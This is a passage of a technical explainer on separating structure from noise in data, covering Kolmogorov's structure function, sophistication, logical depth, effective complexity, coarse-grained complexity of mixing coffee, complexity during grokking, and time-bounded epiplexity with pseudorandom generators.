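As before, x should be a typical member of its model. If all members of S are equally likely, the randomness deficiency becomes

d(x|S) = log2 |S| − K(x|S).

If the deficiency is close to zero, x has every simple property that nearly all members of S have, because otherwise we could describe x more briefly by giving its position among the exceptions.

For example, nearly all strings with 100,000 ones have about half of them in the first 500,000 places. If all the ones are in the first half, specifying their positions takes only about 361,000 bits. Such a string has a deficiency of at least about 108,000 bits, so the set is a poor model for it.

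If x is typical of S, we can replace it with a random member of S and lose only noise. Grünwald and Vitányi connect this to lossy compression, which shrinks images by discarding some of their information. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a picture of rain, where the sender could transmit the message that it is raining and let the receiver choose the drops.

How does typicality relate to the length of the two-part code? By symmetry of information, K(S) + K(x|S) and K(x) + K(S|x) are equal up to a logarithmic term, since both give the complexity of the pair. Rearranging, we get

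K(S) + log2 |S| − K(x) ≈ d(x|S) + K(S|x).

The left side is the number of bits that the two-part code wastes because x is not typical of S, or because S contains information that is not in x. For a typical run of the biased coin, the code wastes almost no bits, since the string has almost no deficiency and we can recover S from it by counting the ones.

A string can be typical of a set that gives it a needlessly long two-part code. Suppose x and y are two separate runs of a million fair coin flips, and let S be the set of all million-bit strings except y. Then x is typical of S, but a program for S has to specify y, so the two-part code takes about two million bits instead of one million.

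If the waste is negligible, S is called a sufficient statistic for x. The term comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who used it for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample.

### The structure function

Every string has at least one sufficient statistic, namely the set {x} that contains only the string itself. It is useless as a model, since it treats all the noise as structure. To find better ones, Kolmogorov looked at how small a set we can get for a given number of bits:

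h_x(α) = the minimum of log2 |S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

This is the structure function of x. Plotted against α, it cannot fall below the line K(x) − α by more than a constant, because the two-part code would then be shorter than the shortest program. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call this line the sufficiency line. The curve reaches zero at about α = K(x), where α bits are enough to describe the set {x}.

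On the way there, it must fall by at least one bit for every bit of α, apart from logarithmic terms. This is because we can cut any set into 1,024 equal pieces, in the order of its list, and use 10 bits to say which piece contains x. The position of x within that piece then takes 10 bits fewer than its position in the whole set.

The minimal sufficient statistic is the set at which the curve first meets the sufficiency line. Models to the left of that point are too simple to capture all the regularity in x. To the right, each extra bit in the model only copies one bit of noise, which is overfitting. The complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic is the amount of structure in x, and the remaining bits of K(x) are noise.

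The table shows h_x for four strings, each a million bits long. One is a text with a complexity of 250,000 bits, 40,000 of which describe its simplest adequate model. The figures for the text are invented, and all figures ignore small constants.

| Limit on K(S), in bits | Fair coin flips | Biased coin flips | 250,000 fair flips, then zeros | Structured text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 469,000 | 250,000 | 875,000 |
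| 1,000 | 999,000 | 468,000 | 249,000 | 560,000 |
| 40,000 | 960,000 | 429,000 | 210,000 | 210,000 |
| 250,000 | 750,000 | 219,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 469,000 | 531,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curve for the fair coin reaches the sufficiency line almost immediately and follows it down to zero. The set of all million-bit strings is already an adequate model, so there is no further structure to find.

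The curve for the biased coin also starts at a million bits, when the limit α allows us to state only the length of the string. It drops by 531,000 bits once α has risen by a few dozen bits, which is enough to state the number of ones. A rougher model, such as "at most one bit in eight is a one", would shorten the first part of the description by perhaps a dozen bits but lengthen the second by about 75,000.

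The text has a curve with several drops. With 100 bits we can say that every eighth bit is zero, as in the standard encoding of plain English. With 1,000 bits we can add rough letter frequencies, and with more we can add spelling and grammar, until the curve reaches the line at 40,000 bits. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) proposes such a series of drops as a definition of emergence, the appearance of new regularities at higher levels of description. The paper shows that the height of each drop equals, up to a logarithmic term, the amount by which the new model reduces the randomness deficiency.

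The last two strings have the same Kolmogorov complexity, and from 40,000 bits onwards they have the same curve. But the minimal sufficient statistic takes less than 100 bits for the flips followed by zeros and 40,000 bits for the text. So in principle Kolmogorov's method, unlike K alone, can separate structure from noise in a single string, without assuming anything about where the string came from.

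However, the theory is not precise enough for small models. Most of its results hold only up to an error of some multiple of log2 n, and log2 n is about 20 bits for a million-bit string. Specifying the number of ones takes a few dozen bits, which is within that margin, so under the theory both the fair and the biased coin flips have practically no structure.

### Sophistication

In the 1980s Moshe Koppel arrived at a similar measure, which he called sophistication. He used programs as models instead of sets. In Vitányi's version, a model is a total function f, meaning one that some program can compute for every input without ever running forever. Let l_x(f) be the length of the shortest input d for which f(d) = x. The sophistication of x is

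soph(x) = the minimum of K(f) over total functions f with K(f) + l_x(f) = K(x),

where the equality has to hold only up to a small slack. The function is the structure, and its input is the noise. Bauwens (2010), in *m-sophistication*, makes the slack an explicit number in the definition, since changing it slightly can change the sophistication of some strings a great deal.

If f did not have to be total, the definition would be trivial, because we could take the universal machine itself as f and the shortest program for x as d. The machine has a constant description length, so no string would have more than a constant amount of structure. This is the same loophole as the set whose list never ends.

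With total functions, the definition agrees with Kolmogorov's up to a logarithmic term. A set gives a function that takes a position and returns the member at that position. A function f gives the set of its outputs on all inputs of up to l_x(f) bits. Every run halts because f is total, and describing the set takes only about log2 n bits more than describing f, to state the number l_x(f). Computable probability distributions also lead to the same values. Bédard and Bergeron note that the "effective complexity" of the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd is essentially the same quantity.

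For a million fair coin flips, we can use the function that returns its input unchanged, so the sophistication is close to zero. At the other extreme, Vitányi proves that for every length n there is a string whose sophistication is at least

n − log2 n − 2 log2 log2 n,

up to a constant. For a million bits this comes to about 999,971. Nearly all the information in such a string is structure.

Totality also explains how a novel full of regularities can compress perfectly into a typical string of a million bits. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a short total program cannot make a string much more sophisticated. If P is an adequate model for x and F is a total function, then drawing from P and applying F gives an adequate model for F(x), with complexity at most K(P) + K(F) plus a constant. But the universal machine that turns the compressed file back into the novel runs forever on some inputs,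 so it is not total, and the novel can be more sophisticated than its shortest program.

### Why short codes find good models

So far we have two ways to judge a set of limited complexity. We can ask how small it is, or we can ask how typical x is of it. Typicality seems closer to what we want from a model, and it was unclear why Kolmogorov had concentrated on size. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the two standards agree. If β_x(α) is the smallest randomness deficiency that x has in any set with K(S) ≤ α, then, up to logarithmic terms,

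β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x).

The curve's height above the sufficiency line is thus the deficiency of the best-fitting model at that complexity. For the structured text, the best 1,000-bit model has a deficiency of 560,000 + 1,000 − 250,000 = 311,000 bits.

One half of the theorem follows from the equation for wasted bits, since the deficiency is never more than the total waste. The other half has to deal with sets like "everything except y", which fit well but waste bits on irrelevant information. Suppose S has complexity i and 2^j members, and k bits of its description are not in x. We can then find a better set:

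1. At least about 2^k sets that are as simple and as small as S must contain x. Otherwise we could pick out S from a list of them with fewer than k bits.
2. There are at most 2^i such sets, with at most 2^j members each. So at most 2^(i+j−k) strings can belong to 2^k or more of them.
3. A program can print these strings in batches, adding a batch when a newly found set brings more strings up to 2^k memberships. If it cuts the batches into pieces of at most 2^(j−k) strings, there are still only about 2^i pieces.
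4. The piece that contains x is therefore a set with a complexity of about i and only 2^(j−k) members. Its two-part code is k bits shorter than that of S.

So if S fits well, some set of about the same complexity has a short two-part code. The equation for wasted bits implies that this set fits at least as well as S, up to logarithmic terms.

When several models are proposed for the same data, we can't show directly that any of them fits, because the randomness deficiency can't be computed. But we can add the length of each proposed program to the logarithm of the size of the set it prints. By the theorem, minimizing this sum over models up to a given complexity also finds a model that fits about as well as any of them can. This holds for each individual string, not just with high probability, even if the true source of the data isn't among the candidates.

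The second part of the code, however, must be the plain position in the set, without further compression. Suppose the data are a million zeros, and we compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on zero. Given either model, a very short program can print the data, so we couldn't tell the models apart by their fully compressed code lengths. The plain code takes a million bits under the fair coin and none under the coin that always lands on zero.

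A set of strings of the same length also defines a predictor, which gives each possible next bit a probability equal to the share of the remaining members that continue with it. For example, if the set is the four strings of length 4 that contain a single one, the successive bits of 0001 get probabilities 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 1. These multiply to 1/4, so the total log loss is 2 bits, the logarithm of the size of the set. Conversely, if a predictor's total log loss on x is at most m bits, then at most 2^m strings of that length have a loss that low, and they form a set that contains x. Up to logarithmic terms, h_x(α) is therefore also the smallest total log loss on x among predictors of complexity at most α.

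### Strings with no simple model

In his 1974 abstract, Kolmogorov calls a string random in a negative sense if it merely lacks a short description. It is random in a positive sense if its curve also reaches the sufficiency line at a small α, so that some simple random process would typically produce strings like it. A string with a simple adequate model is called stochastic.

Vereshchagin and Shen give a short proof, first published by Shen in 1983, that non-stochastic strings exist. Their existence is not obvious. A string x of low complexity is stochastic, because {x} is a simple model for it. Coin flips rarely produce a non-stochastic string, because the outcome is nearly always typical of the process that produced it.

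Consider all sets that have a complexity of at most 300,000 bits and at most 2^600,000 members. There are at most 2^300,000 such sets, so together they contain at most 2^900,000 strings. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so most of them are in none of these sets. Let u be the first string, in alphabetical order, that is in none of them. Any set that contains u and has a complexity of at most 300,000 bits must then have more than 2^600,000 members.

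However, u is not very complex. If we have the program that runs longest among all halting programs of up to 300,000 bits, we can count its steps and run the others for the same number of steps. This gives us every set on the list, so we can find u, the first string that is in none of them. K(u) is therefore at most about 300,000 bits, and K(u|S) cannot be larger for any set S. In every set of complexity up to 300,000 bits, the deficiency of u is then at least about 600,000 − 300,000 = 300,000 bits. The only adequate models are about as complex as u, so practically all of its information counts as structure.

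Vereshchagin and Vitányi extended this method, using a different limit on the size of the sets at each level of complexity. They proved that almost every curve that could be a structure function is one. For any curve that starts at n or below, falls by at least one bit per bit of α, and reaches zero at some k, there is a string about n bits long, with a complexity of about k bits, whose structure function follows the curve. The error is logarithmic in n, plus a term that depends on how complicated the curve is. There are therefore strings whose curve matches, or very nearly matches, the one invented for the structured text.

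At the extreme, a string of 1,000,000 bits can have a complexity of 300,000 bits and a curve that falls from 1,000,000 to 700,000 at the slowest possible rate, then drops straight to zero. Models of fewer than 300,000 bits do no better than copying out part of the string. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings antistochastic and note that any 300,000 of their bits are enough to reconstruct the other 700,000, with only a logarithmic amount of extra information.

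Non-stochastic strings can also have nearly the same K as coin flips. Some million-bit strings with a complexity of about 999,000 bits have a deficiency of about 1,000 bits in every model whose own complexity is below that, whereas an adequate model for a million coin flips takes only a few dozen bits.

### How rare these strings are

The existence proof relies on knowing which program runs longest. Vereshchagin and Shen show that every non-stochastic string also contains a lot of information about which programs halt. Suppose x has complexity k, and list all strings of complexity at most k in the order a computer would find them by running all programs in parallel. If many strings come after x, we can cut the list into large blocks, and the block that contains x is a simple, adequate model. If few strings come after x, we can use x to calculate almost exactly how long the list is, and knowing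 that length would let us work out which short programs never halt.

Random processes almost never produce strings with much information about any fixed object u. To say that x contains at least d bits about u means that K(x) − K(x|u) ≥ d. For these strings,

2^-K(x) ≤ 2^-d × 2^-K(x|u).

By Kraft's inequality, the values 2^-K(x|u) sum to at most 1, so the total weight of all these strings is at most 2^-d. By the coding theorem, the probability that a given program fed with coin flips prints one of them is also at most 2^-d, up to a constant factor.

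For n-bit strings whose simplest adequate model takes more than α bits, the resulting limit is 2^-α times some power of n. A short program with access to coin flips would therefore print a text like the one in the table with a probability of roughly 2^-40,000. Levin had proved an early version of the theorem about curves after Kolmogorov asked him how the function could behave. He told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published it because he did not believe that strings with significant information about the halting problem could exist in the world.

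## Why is that split hard to use?

Every string has a minimal sufficient statistic, but no program can find it for every string. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, but people still use it because a compressed file gives an upper bound on K(x). The amount of structure in a string has no such one-sided bound.

We can approximate the structure function from above by running all programs of up to α bits in parallel and keeping the smallest set containing x that any of them has printed. But to find where the curve meets the sufficiency line, we also need K(x), and our estimate of K(x) may still fall. Finding a shorter program for x can disqualify a set that looked sufficient and so raise our estimate of the structure, while finding a simpler set that qualifies lowers it.

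Suppose we have a million binary digits of π but haven't yet found a short program for them. The set of all million-bit strings then looks like a sufficient model, and we would conclude that the string has a few dozen bits of structure. Once we find a 1,000-bit program, we see that describing the string with that model takes about 999,000 bits more than necessary, and our estimate of its structure may rise to 1,000 bits.

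Vitányi shows that anyone who could compute K could also compute sophistication. In practice, sophistication is still harder to work with than K, because even approximating it requires solving two linked optimization problems, one over models and one over ways to specify x given the model (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, 2014).

### Small changes in the slack

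Sophistication also depends on how many wasted bits we allow in the two-part code. Take again the million-bit strings with a complexity of about 999,000 bits and a deficiency of about 1,000 bits in every simpler model. The sophistication of such a string is about 999,000 if we allow 500 wasted bits, but it drops to a few dozen if we allow 1,500, because the model "any million bits" then qualifies.

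Much smaller changes can have nearly the same effect. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, prove that for any large enough slack c, the sophistication of infinitely many strings falls by at least three quarters of the string's length when the slack grows from c to c + e log c. Here e is a constant, so the extra slack doesn't depend on the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of the slack, not a single number.

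If we want a single number, we can use coarse sophistication, which adds the slack to the result and takes the minimum:

csoph(x) = the minimum over c of c + soph_c(x).

For the strings above, coarse sophistication is a little over 1,000 bits. For the structured text with 40,000 bits in its simplest adequate model, it stays at about 40,000, because simpler models waste hundreds of thousands of bits. By this measure, an n-bit string x can never have much more than n/2 bits of structure, because the set {x} gives a value of at most about K(x) and the set of all n-bit strings gives at most about n − K(x).

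Coarse sophistication is no easier to compute, which is a more serious problem than instability. Bauwens proves that no procedure whose estimates only rise, or only fall, can approximate it, even to within an error almost as large as its value.

### Models that describe the halting problem

Vereshchagin and Shen show that the minimal sufficient statistic for x may contain information about which programs halt, instead of describing the regularities in x as we would like.

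Let m be the complexity of x, and list all strings of complexity at most m in the order a search finds them. Then cut the list into pieces whose sizes are powers of two, largest first. A list of 13 strings, for example, has pieces of 8, 4 and 1, because 13 is 1101 in binary. To print the piece of 4, a program needs only the first two digits, 11, and the number of digits that follow. It runs the search until 12 strings have appeared and prints the last four.

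A real list has roughly 2^m strings, and describing a piece with 2^j members takes about m − j bits. The position of x in its piece takes the other j bits. The two-part code is therefore about m bits long, which makes the piece a sufficient statistic. But its description consists of the leading digits of the list's length, and those digits carry the same information as the answers to the halting problem for programs of up to about m − j bits. (The answers fit into so few bits because the number of programs that halt is enough to work out which ones do.)

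We often can't avoid these pieces by choosing a different sufficient set. For any set that contains x, Vereshchagin and Shen show that some such list has a piece that is about as simple as the set, has a two-part code about as short as the set's, and can be computed from the set by a short program. If the structure function drops steeply just before it reaches the sufficiency line, the piece and the minimal sufficient statistic contain the same information, up to logarithmic terms.

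They imagine digitizing a scratched old recording. To remove the noise, we would want the first part of the code to hold the original music and the second part the scratches. But if two recordings have equally complex minimal statistics, and both curves drop steeply, their first parts contain the same information, which is about halting programs and not about music. This is a serious problem for using the split to remove noise. The number of bits of structure is still informative about x, but the bits themselves don't usefully describe it.

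### Narrower classes of models

One reply is to allow only certain sets as models. For a message sent through a channel that flips some of its bits, a natural choice is the Hamming balls, each containing all strings that differ from a central string in at most r places. Much of the theory still holds, but less precisely. The error in the theorem about possible curves grows from a multiple of log n to a multiple of √(n log n). For a million bits, log n is about 20 and √(n log n) is about 4,500.

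This restriction assumes that noise means flipped bits, so a string with a different kind of regularity can seem to have no simple model. Vereshchagin and Shen construct an easily described set whose members are so spread out that every ball of a certain size contains at most n of them. That set is a simple, adequate model for a typical member x. But any ball of that size containing x is about as complex as x, because we could identify x from the ball and a short index for x among the set's few members in that ball.

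Another reply still allows any finite set as a model but requires a short total program that computes the model from x. Vereshchagin and Shen call such models strong. In effect, a simple rule must sort all strings into classes, and the model is the class that contains x. If x is a meaningful text followed by random bits, the set of all strings that begin with that text is a strong model, because a program can cut any string at the same place. Milovanov proved that some strings have a good strong model even though every piece from a simply generated list is either not strong or clearly differs from that model in complexity or size.

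But some strings have good models and no good strong ones. For example, one 900,000-bit string has a complexity of 600,000 bits and a sufficient model of 300,000 bits. Even if we allow the total program to be 300,000 bits long, no strong model simpler than the string does better than copying out part of it. Requiring strong models can therefore double the amount of structure we find. Antunes and colleagues add that some random experiments have a non-negligible probability of producing strings with a large amount of this kind of structure, whereas large ordinary sophistication is extremely rare.

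### No examples to test against

A string's sophistication, the amount of structure in it, can't be much greater than its Kolmogorov complexity, so proving that the sophistication is high would also prove that the complexity is high. By Chaitin's theorem, a fixed system of axioms can't prove that any specific string has Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues contrast that limit, often a few thousand bits, with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

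Coin tosses almost certainly give a complex string, but almost never a highly sophisticated one. So we have no string with a known high sophistication on which to test a practical method for estimating it.

### A short law and random data

The most serious problem is that sophistication would be low for most things we want to call complex, even if we could compute it perfectly. A short program with access to coin flips almost never prints a highly sophisticated string. If it prints x, the set of all the program's outputs that are about as probable as x is a simple model, and x is almost certainly typical of that set. Aaronson and his co-authors point out that this applies to physical systems with simple rules.

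The program could simulate cream mixing into coffee. A short law and random data account for the swirls, however intricate, so their sophistication is low. If the laws of physics and the early state of the universe also have short descriptions, the same argument applies to almost everything, including English prose. The invented figure of 40,000 bits of structure in a text would then almost certainly be far too high.

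No choice of slack solves this problem. But the argument depends on unlimited computing time, because finding all the equally probable outcomes of a physical process could take astronomically long. Aaronson and colleagues note that it fails for versions of sophistication that limit computation. Other researchers have measured something other than sophistication.

### Logical depth: time instead of length

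In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring how long a string takes to compute from a nearly shortest description. In a simple version, the logical depth of x at significance level s is the least running time of any program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program essentially copies it out.

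Bennett's example of a deep object is a table of the daily positions of the Moon and planets for a hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the initial conditions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating the positions, and depth measures that work.

Depth and sophistication are closely related if we convert running times into program lengths. The busy beaver function BB(k) is the longest time that any k-bit program runs before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. Antunes and colleagues use it to replace a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long and then halts. On this scale, depth and sophistication agree up to logarithmic changes in their values and in the slack.

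One half of the proof is easy. A program for a model S can also measure how long it takes to decode every member of S. Therefore x has a two-part program that finishes within about BB(K(S)) steps, so the depth of x on this scale is at most about K(S).

The converse explains why we shouldn't expect to meet highly sophisticated strings. If a string had 40,000 bits of structure, every nearly shortest program for it would run for about BB(40,000) steps, far longer than any physical process could last. The digits of π take some time to compute, so they have some depth in ordinary units, but they are shallow on the busy beaver scale. Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, shows that the agreement between depth and sophistication can fail when both are measured relative to extra information that helps solve the halting problem.

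Ordinary running time avoids the enormous scale, but Aaronson and colleagues object that complicated patterns need not take long to produce. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, quickly generates intricate shapes, as does cream mixing into coffee. Depth is also at least as hard to estimate as sophistication. Bennett's measure doesn't label any bits as noise, but the user still has to choose the significance level that determines which programs count as plausible histories of the string.

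### Effective complexity

Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed effective complexity in the 1990s, with probability distributions as models. As Antunes and colleagues state the definition, a distribution P is a good model of x if

K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(x) + c and −log2 P(x) ≤ H(P) + c,

where H(P) is the entropy of P. The first condition rules out models that waste bits, and the second rules out models under which x would be unusually improbable. The effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest good model.

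This is essentially the same quantity as sophistication, so it has the same difficulties unless we also limit the time for computing P, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested.

Before anyone can split a physical system into structure and noise, someone has to turn it into a string, deciding how much detail to record and how to encode it. A photograph of a gas and a list of its molecules' positions are different strings with different regularities, so the choice of description may remove part of the noise before the analysis starts.

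Gell-Mann and Lloyd wanted to discard this arbitrariness when defining the information in a system. Bédard and Bergeron disagree, because they think a good scientist must be free to probe a system in new ways. In their view, the string is always objective data about something, and even if a dishonest scientist makes up the bits, a good model of them will describe what was happening in the scientist's brain.

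### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues chose a measure they could calculate. They blur an image of the system, compress the result, and call the length of the compressed file the system's apparent complexity. This amounts to using one model, the set of all states that look the same after blurring, instead of searching for the best one.

They tested it on a simulated coffee cup, a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at every step the program swaps one cream particle with a neighbouring coffee particle. In the non-interacting version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves one cell in a random direction at every step.

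To blur the grid, they replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it. They sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. They used the compressed size of the original grid to estimate entropy.

In both versions, the entropy estimate rose as the liquids mixed, while the apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak apparent complexity grew in proportion to the grid's width, and the maximum entropy grew in proportion to the number of cells.

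But part of this result was an artefact. When the liquids have partly mixed, the blurred image fades gradually from cream to coffee, so some row must lie on the border between two levels. Tiny random differences push neighbouring cells in that row to different levels, and gzip has to encode the resulting speckles.

To correct this, the researchers used seven levels and set any cell within one level of its row's most common value to that value. The rise and fall remained in the interacting version, but the peak largely disappeared in the non-interacting version.

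They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The particles move independently, so the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on its row and the time. If the squares are large enough, the actual amounts are almost certainly close to these averages. For a grid n cells wide after t steps, the corrected image then has a complexity of at most about log2 n + log2 t bits plus a constant. For a grid a million cells wide after a trillion steps, that is about 60 bits plus the constant.

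No one has proved that the interacting version does become complex. The size of a compressed file gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, and a better compressor might find a short description of the swirls. The correction also relies on knowing that cells in the same row should look alike.

What counts as noise depends mainly on the blurring. Aaronson and colleagues chose the size of the squares by experiment. They justify averaging over nearby cells on the grounds that particles interact only with their neighbours and observers see large features more easily than small ones. These are good reasons for a cup of coffee, but they wouldn't apply to an encrypted file or a computer program, where changing a single character can matter.

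### Following a network's weights during grokking

For a neural network, the loss function can take the place of blurring. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) uses it to track the complexity of networks that first memorize their training examples and only much later generalize. Much of the detail in a network's weights is left over from the random starting values and the randomness of training. DeMoss and colleagues discard this detail if doing so barely changes the training loss.

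The procedure replaces each weight matrix with a simpler approximation where that saves space, rounds the numbers, and compresses the result with bzip2. An automated search looks for the settings that give the smallest file while keeping the training loss within a tolerance ε of the original. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler compression.

They trained small transformers to add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations for each operation. They regularized some of the networks with a combination of weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty that favours simpler weight matrices. The complexity of these networks rose while they memorized the examples and fell as they began to generalize. Without regularization, the complexity stayed high and the networks never generalized.

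Compressing the raw weights with bzip2 gave an almost flat line, because noise dominated the file. Rounding alone gave estimates about twice as large as the full method's, and did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay. So whether we see the pattern can depend on how well we remove the noise.

The experiment supports a link between generalization and shorter descriptions, but the bounds remained vacuous. The addition task had only about 2,550 training examples, so the file would have to be smaller than about 900 bytes for the Hoeffding penalty to fall below 1. The regularizer also favours the kind of simple matrices that the compression method exploits, which may explain part of the fall in complexity.

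The tolerance ε determines what counts as noise. A larger ε gives the same network a lower complexity, although DeMoss and colleagues found the rise and fall in complexity at every tolerance they tried. In principle, one could choose ε by minimizing the length of a two-part code for the training data, with the simplified network as its first part.

Even then, the method removes noise only from the weights. If a network has memorized a wrong label, deleting the weights that store it raises the training loss, so the method may keep the label as part of the network's structure.

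## Does limiting the observer's computation separate noise from structure?

Sophistication is low for almost everything we would call complex, because its models can run for any length of time. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure for an observer who has to predict the data within a set number of steps. The measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is the length of the best model that can make its predictions within that limit. Anything this model can't predict counts as noise, even if a slower program could predict it.

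### Pseudorandom numbers

Computers usually calculate their random numbers. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. For example, the software library JAX generates random numbers by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Suppose a generator G turns a seed of k bits into n bits. A test is a program that reads n bits and outputs yes or no. Its advantage, ε, is the difference between its chance of outputting yes on G's output and on n fair coin flips. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. G is pseudorandom if the advantage of every polynomial-time test shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every c. Equivalently, no polynomial-time program can predict the next bit of G's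 output noticeably better than chance.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. The generator and the seed together are a program for the output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 bits plus a constant. Limiting the program's running time doesn't change this, because the generator is fast. But someone who sees the output without the seed would have to search up to 2^256 seeds to find the pattern, so to them the output looks like a million bits of noise.

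### Models with a time limit

A time-bounded model is a program P that can do two things within T(n) steps. It can calculate the probability P(x) of any given n-bit string x, and it can draw a random string according to those probabilities. For a source X, let P\* be the time-bounded model that minimizes

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over strings from the source. If two models tie, the shorter one wins. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P\*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits that P\* needs to encode the data.

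This is a two-part code with a time limit, averaged over a source. In machine learning, X is usually an entire dataset, so even a long model can save more bits than its own length. For n fair coin flips, the best model is a very short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. If a source prints either 010101... or 101010..., each with probability 1/2, both quantities are small.

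The model must calculate probabilities as well as produce samples. Otherwise the pseudorandom generator would be an excellent model of its own output. To calculate the probability of a particular million-bit string, the generator's program would have to find the seeds that produce it.

Finzi and colleagues show that putting a time limit on sophistication would give every string a constant amount of structure. Sophistication avoids triviality by requiring the model to halt on every input, which rules out a universal machine. But we can add a timer to a universal machine, so that it stops after a fixed number of steps and prints 0 if it hasn't finished. This machine always halts and has a short description, so it qualifies as a model for every string, and all the other information moves into its input. Epiplexity rules out this machine, because calculating the probability of an output would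 mean checking a huge number of inputs.

### A million bits of noise from 256

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial time limit, the output of a pseudorandom generator satisfies

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is only 0.001 bits.

The proof turns any model that compresses the output into a test that exposes the generator:

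1. Take a fast model P and ask whether it gives a string x a probability of at least 2^-(n−t). If so, P saves at least t bits on x.
2. The probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass. A string of n coin flips therefore passes with probability at most 2^-t.
3. The generator's output passes with probability at most 2^-t + ε. Otherwise this question would be a test with an advantage above ε.
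4. Adding up these probabilities for t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average.

So the second part of the code takes nearly n bits. The coin-flip model gives a total of n bits plus a constant, and the best model's total can't be longer, which leaves only a constant number of bits for its program.

The theorem is about seeds of growing length, so to apply it to a 256-bit seed, we have to assume that no test within the time limit has more than a tiny advantage. Under that assumption, the table compares the generator's output with real coin flips, leaving out constants.

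| Measure, in bits | Million bits from a random 256-bit seed | Million coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 256 | 1,000,000 |
| Shannon entropy of the source | 256 | 1,000,000 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity | near zero | near zero |

A deterministic calculation can therefore create time-bounded entropy. The seed has 256 bits of it, and the output has almost 1,000,000. Kolmogorov complexity can't grow like this, because K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant.

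With unlimited time, a model could try every seed and give each possible output a probability of 2^-256. The noise would then shrink to 256 bits, and the epiplexity would be the combined length of the generator and the search routine.

These results treat the seed as random. If the source instead always prints the same million bits from one fixed seed, a fast model can contain the seed and give that string a probability of 1. The time-bounded entropy is then zero, and the 256 bits of the seed count as structure. So epiplexity divides the information in a source, while Kolmogorov asked how to divide the information in a single string.

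### How much structure can a source have?

Highly sophisticated strings exist, but random processes almost never produce them. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n under polynomial time limits.

The proof uses a family of functions, each with its own secret m-bit key. Without the key, no fast program can distinguish one of these functions from a random function. The source prints a random m-bit string x, followed by the function's output for x. A model that contains the key can predict that output perfectly from x, so its two-part code takes about 2m bits, m for the key and m for x.

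There are only about 2m programs of up to log2 m bits. Each can model the source well for at most a tiny fraction of keys, since otherwise we could use it to detect the function. For large m, there is therefore some key whose source none of these programs models well, so the best model for that source must have more than log2 m bits.

This is a weak guarantee. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and doubling the length of the data adds only 1. Epiplexity may grow much faster. Finzi and colleagues estimate that for text and images it grows as a power of the dataset's size, but they haven't proved this. Their proof also doesn't identify a key that works.

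The example shows that "structure" has a technical meaning here. A secret key is a string of random bits, but it counts as structure because it helps predict every output. The definition limits how long the finished model runs, not how long it takes to find the model, so the key counts as structure even if no one could discover it.

### Measuring epiplexity with neural networks

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train transformers and estimate epiplexity as the description length of the trained network, which they mostly measure with requential coding. To estimate the time-bounded entropy, they scale the network's loss on held-out data up to the size of the dataset.

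Here the time limit includes training. A network with N weights takes about 6N arithmetic operations per training token and 2N per token it later predicts. The researchers train networks of many sizes for different lengths of time and, for each computing budget, keep the one with the shortest two-part code.

They also tried prequential estimates, which are easier to get from an ordinary training run. These estimates were typically several times larger than the other method's, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

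### Three simple rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They used datasets with 100 million output tokens and found large differences between three of the 256 possible rules.

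| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

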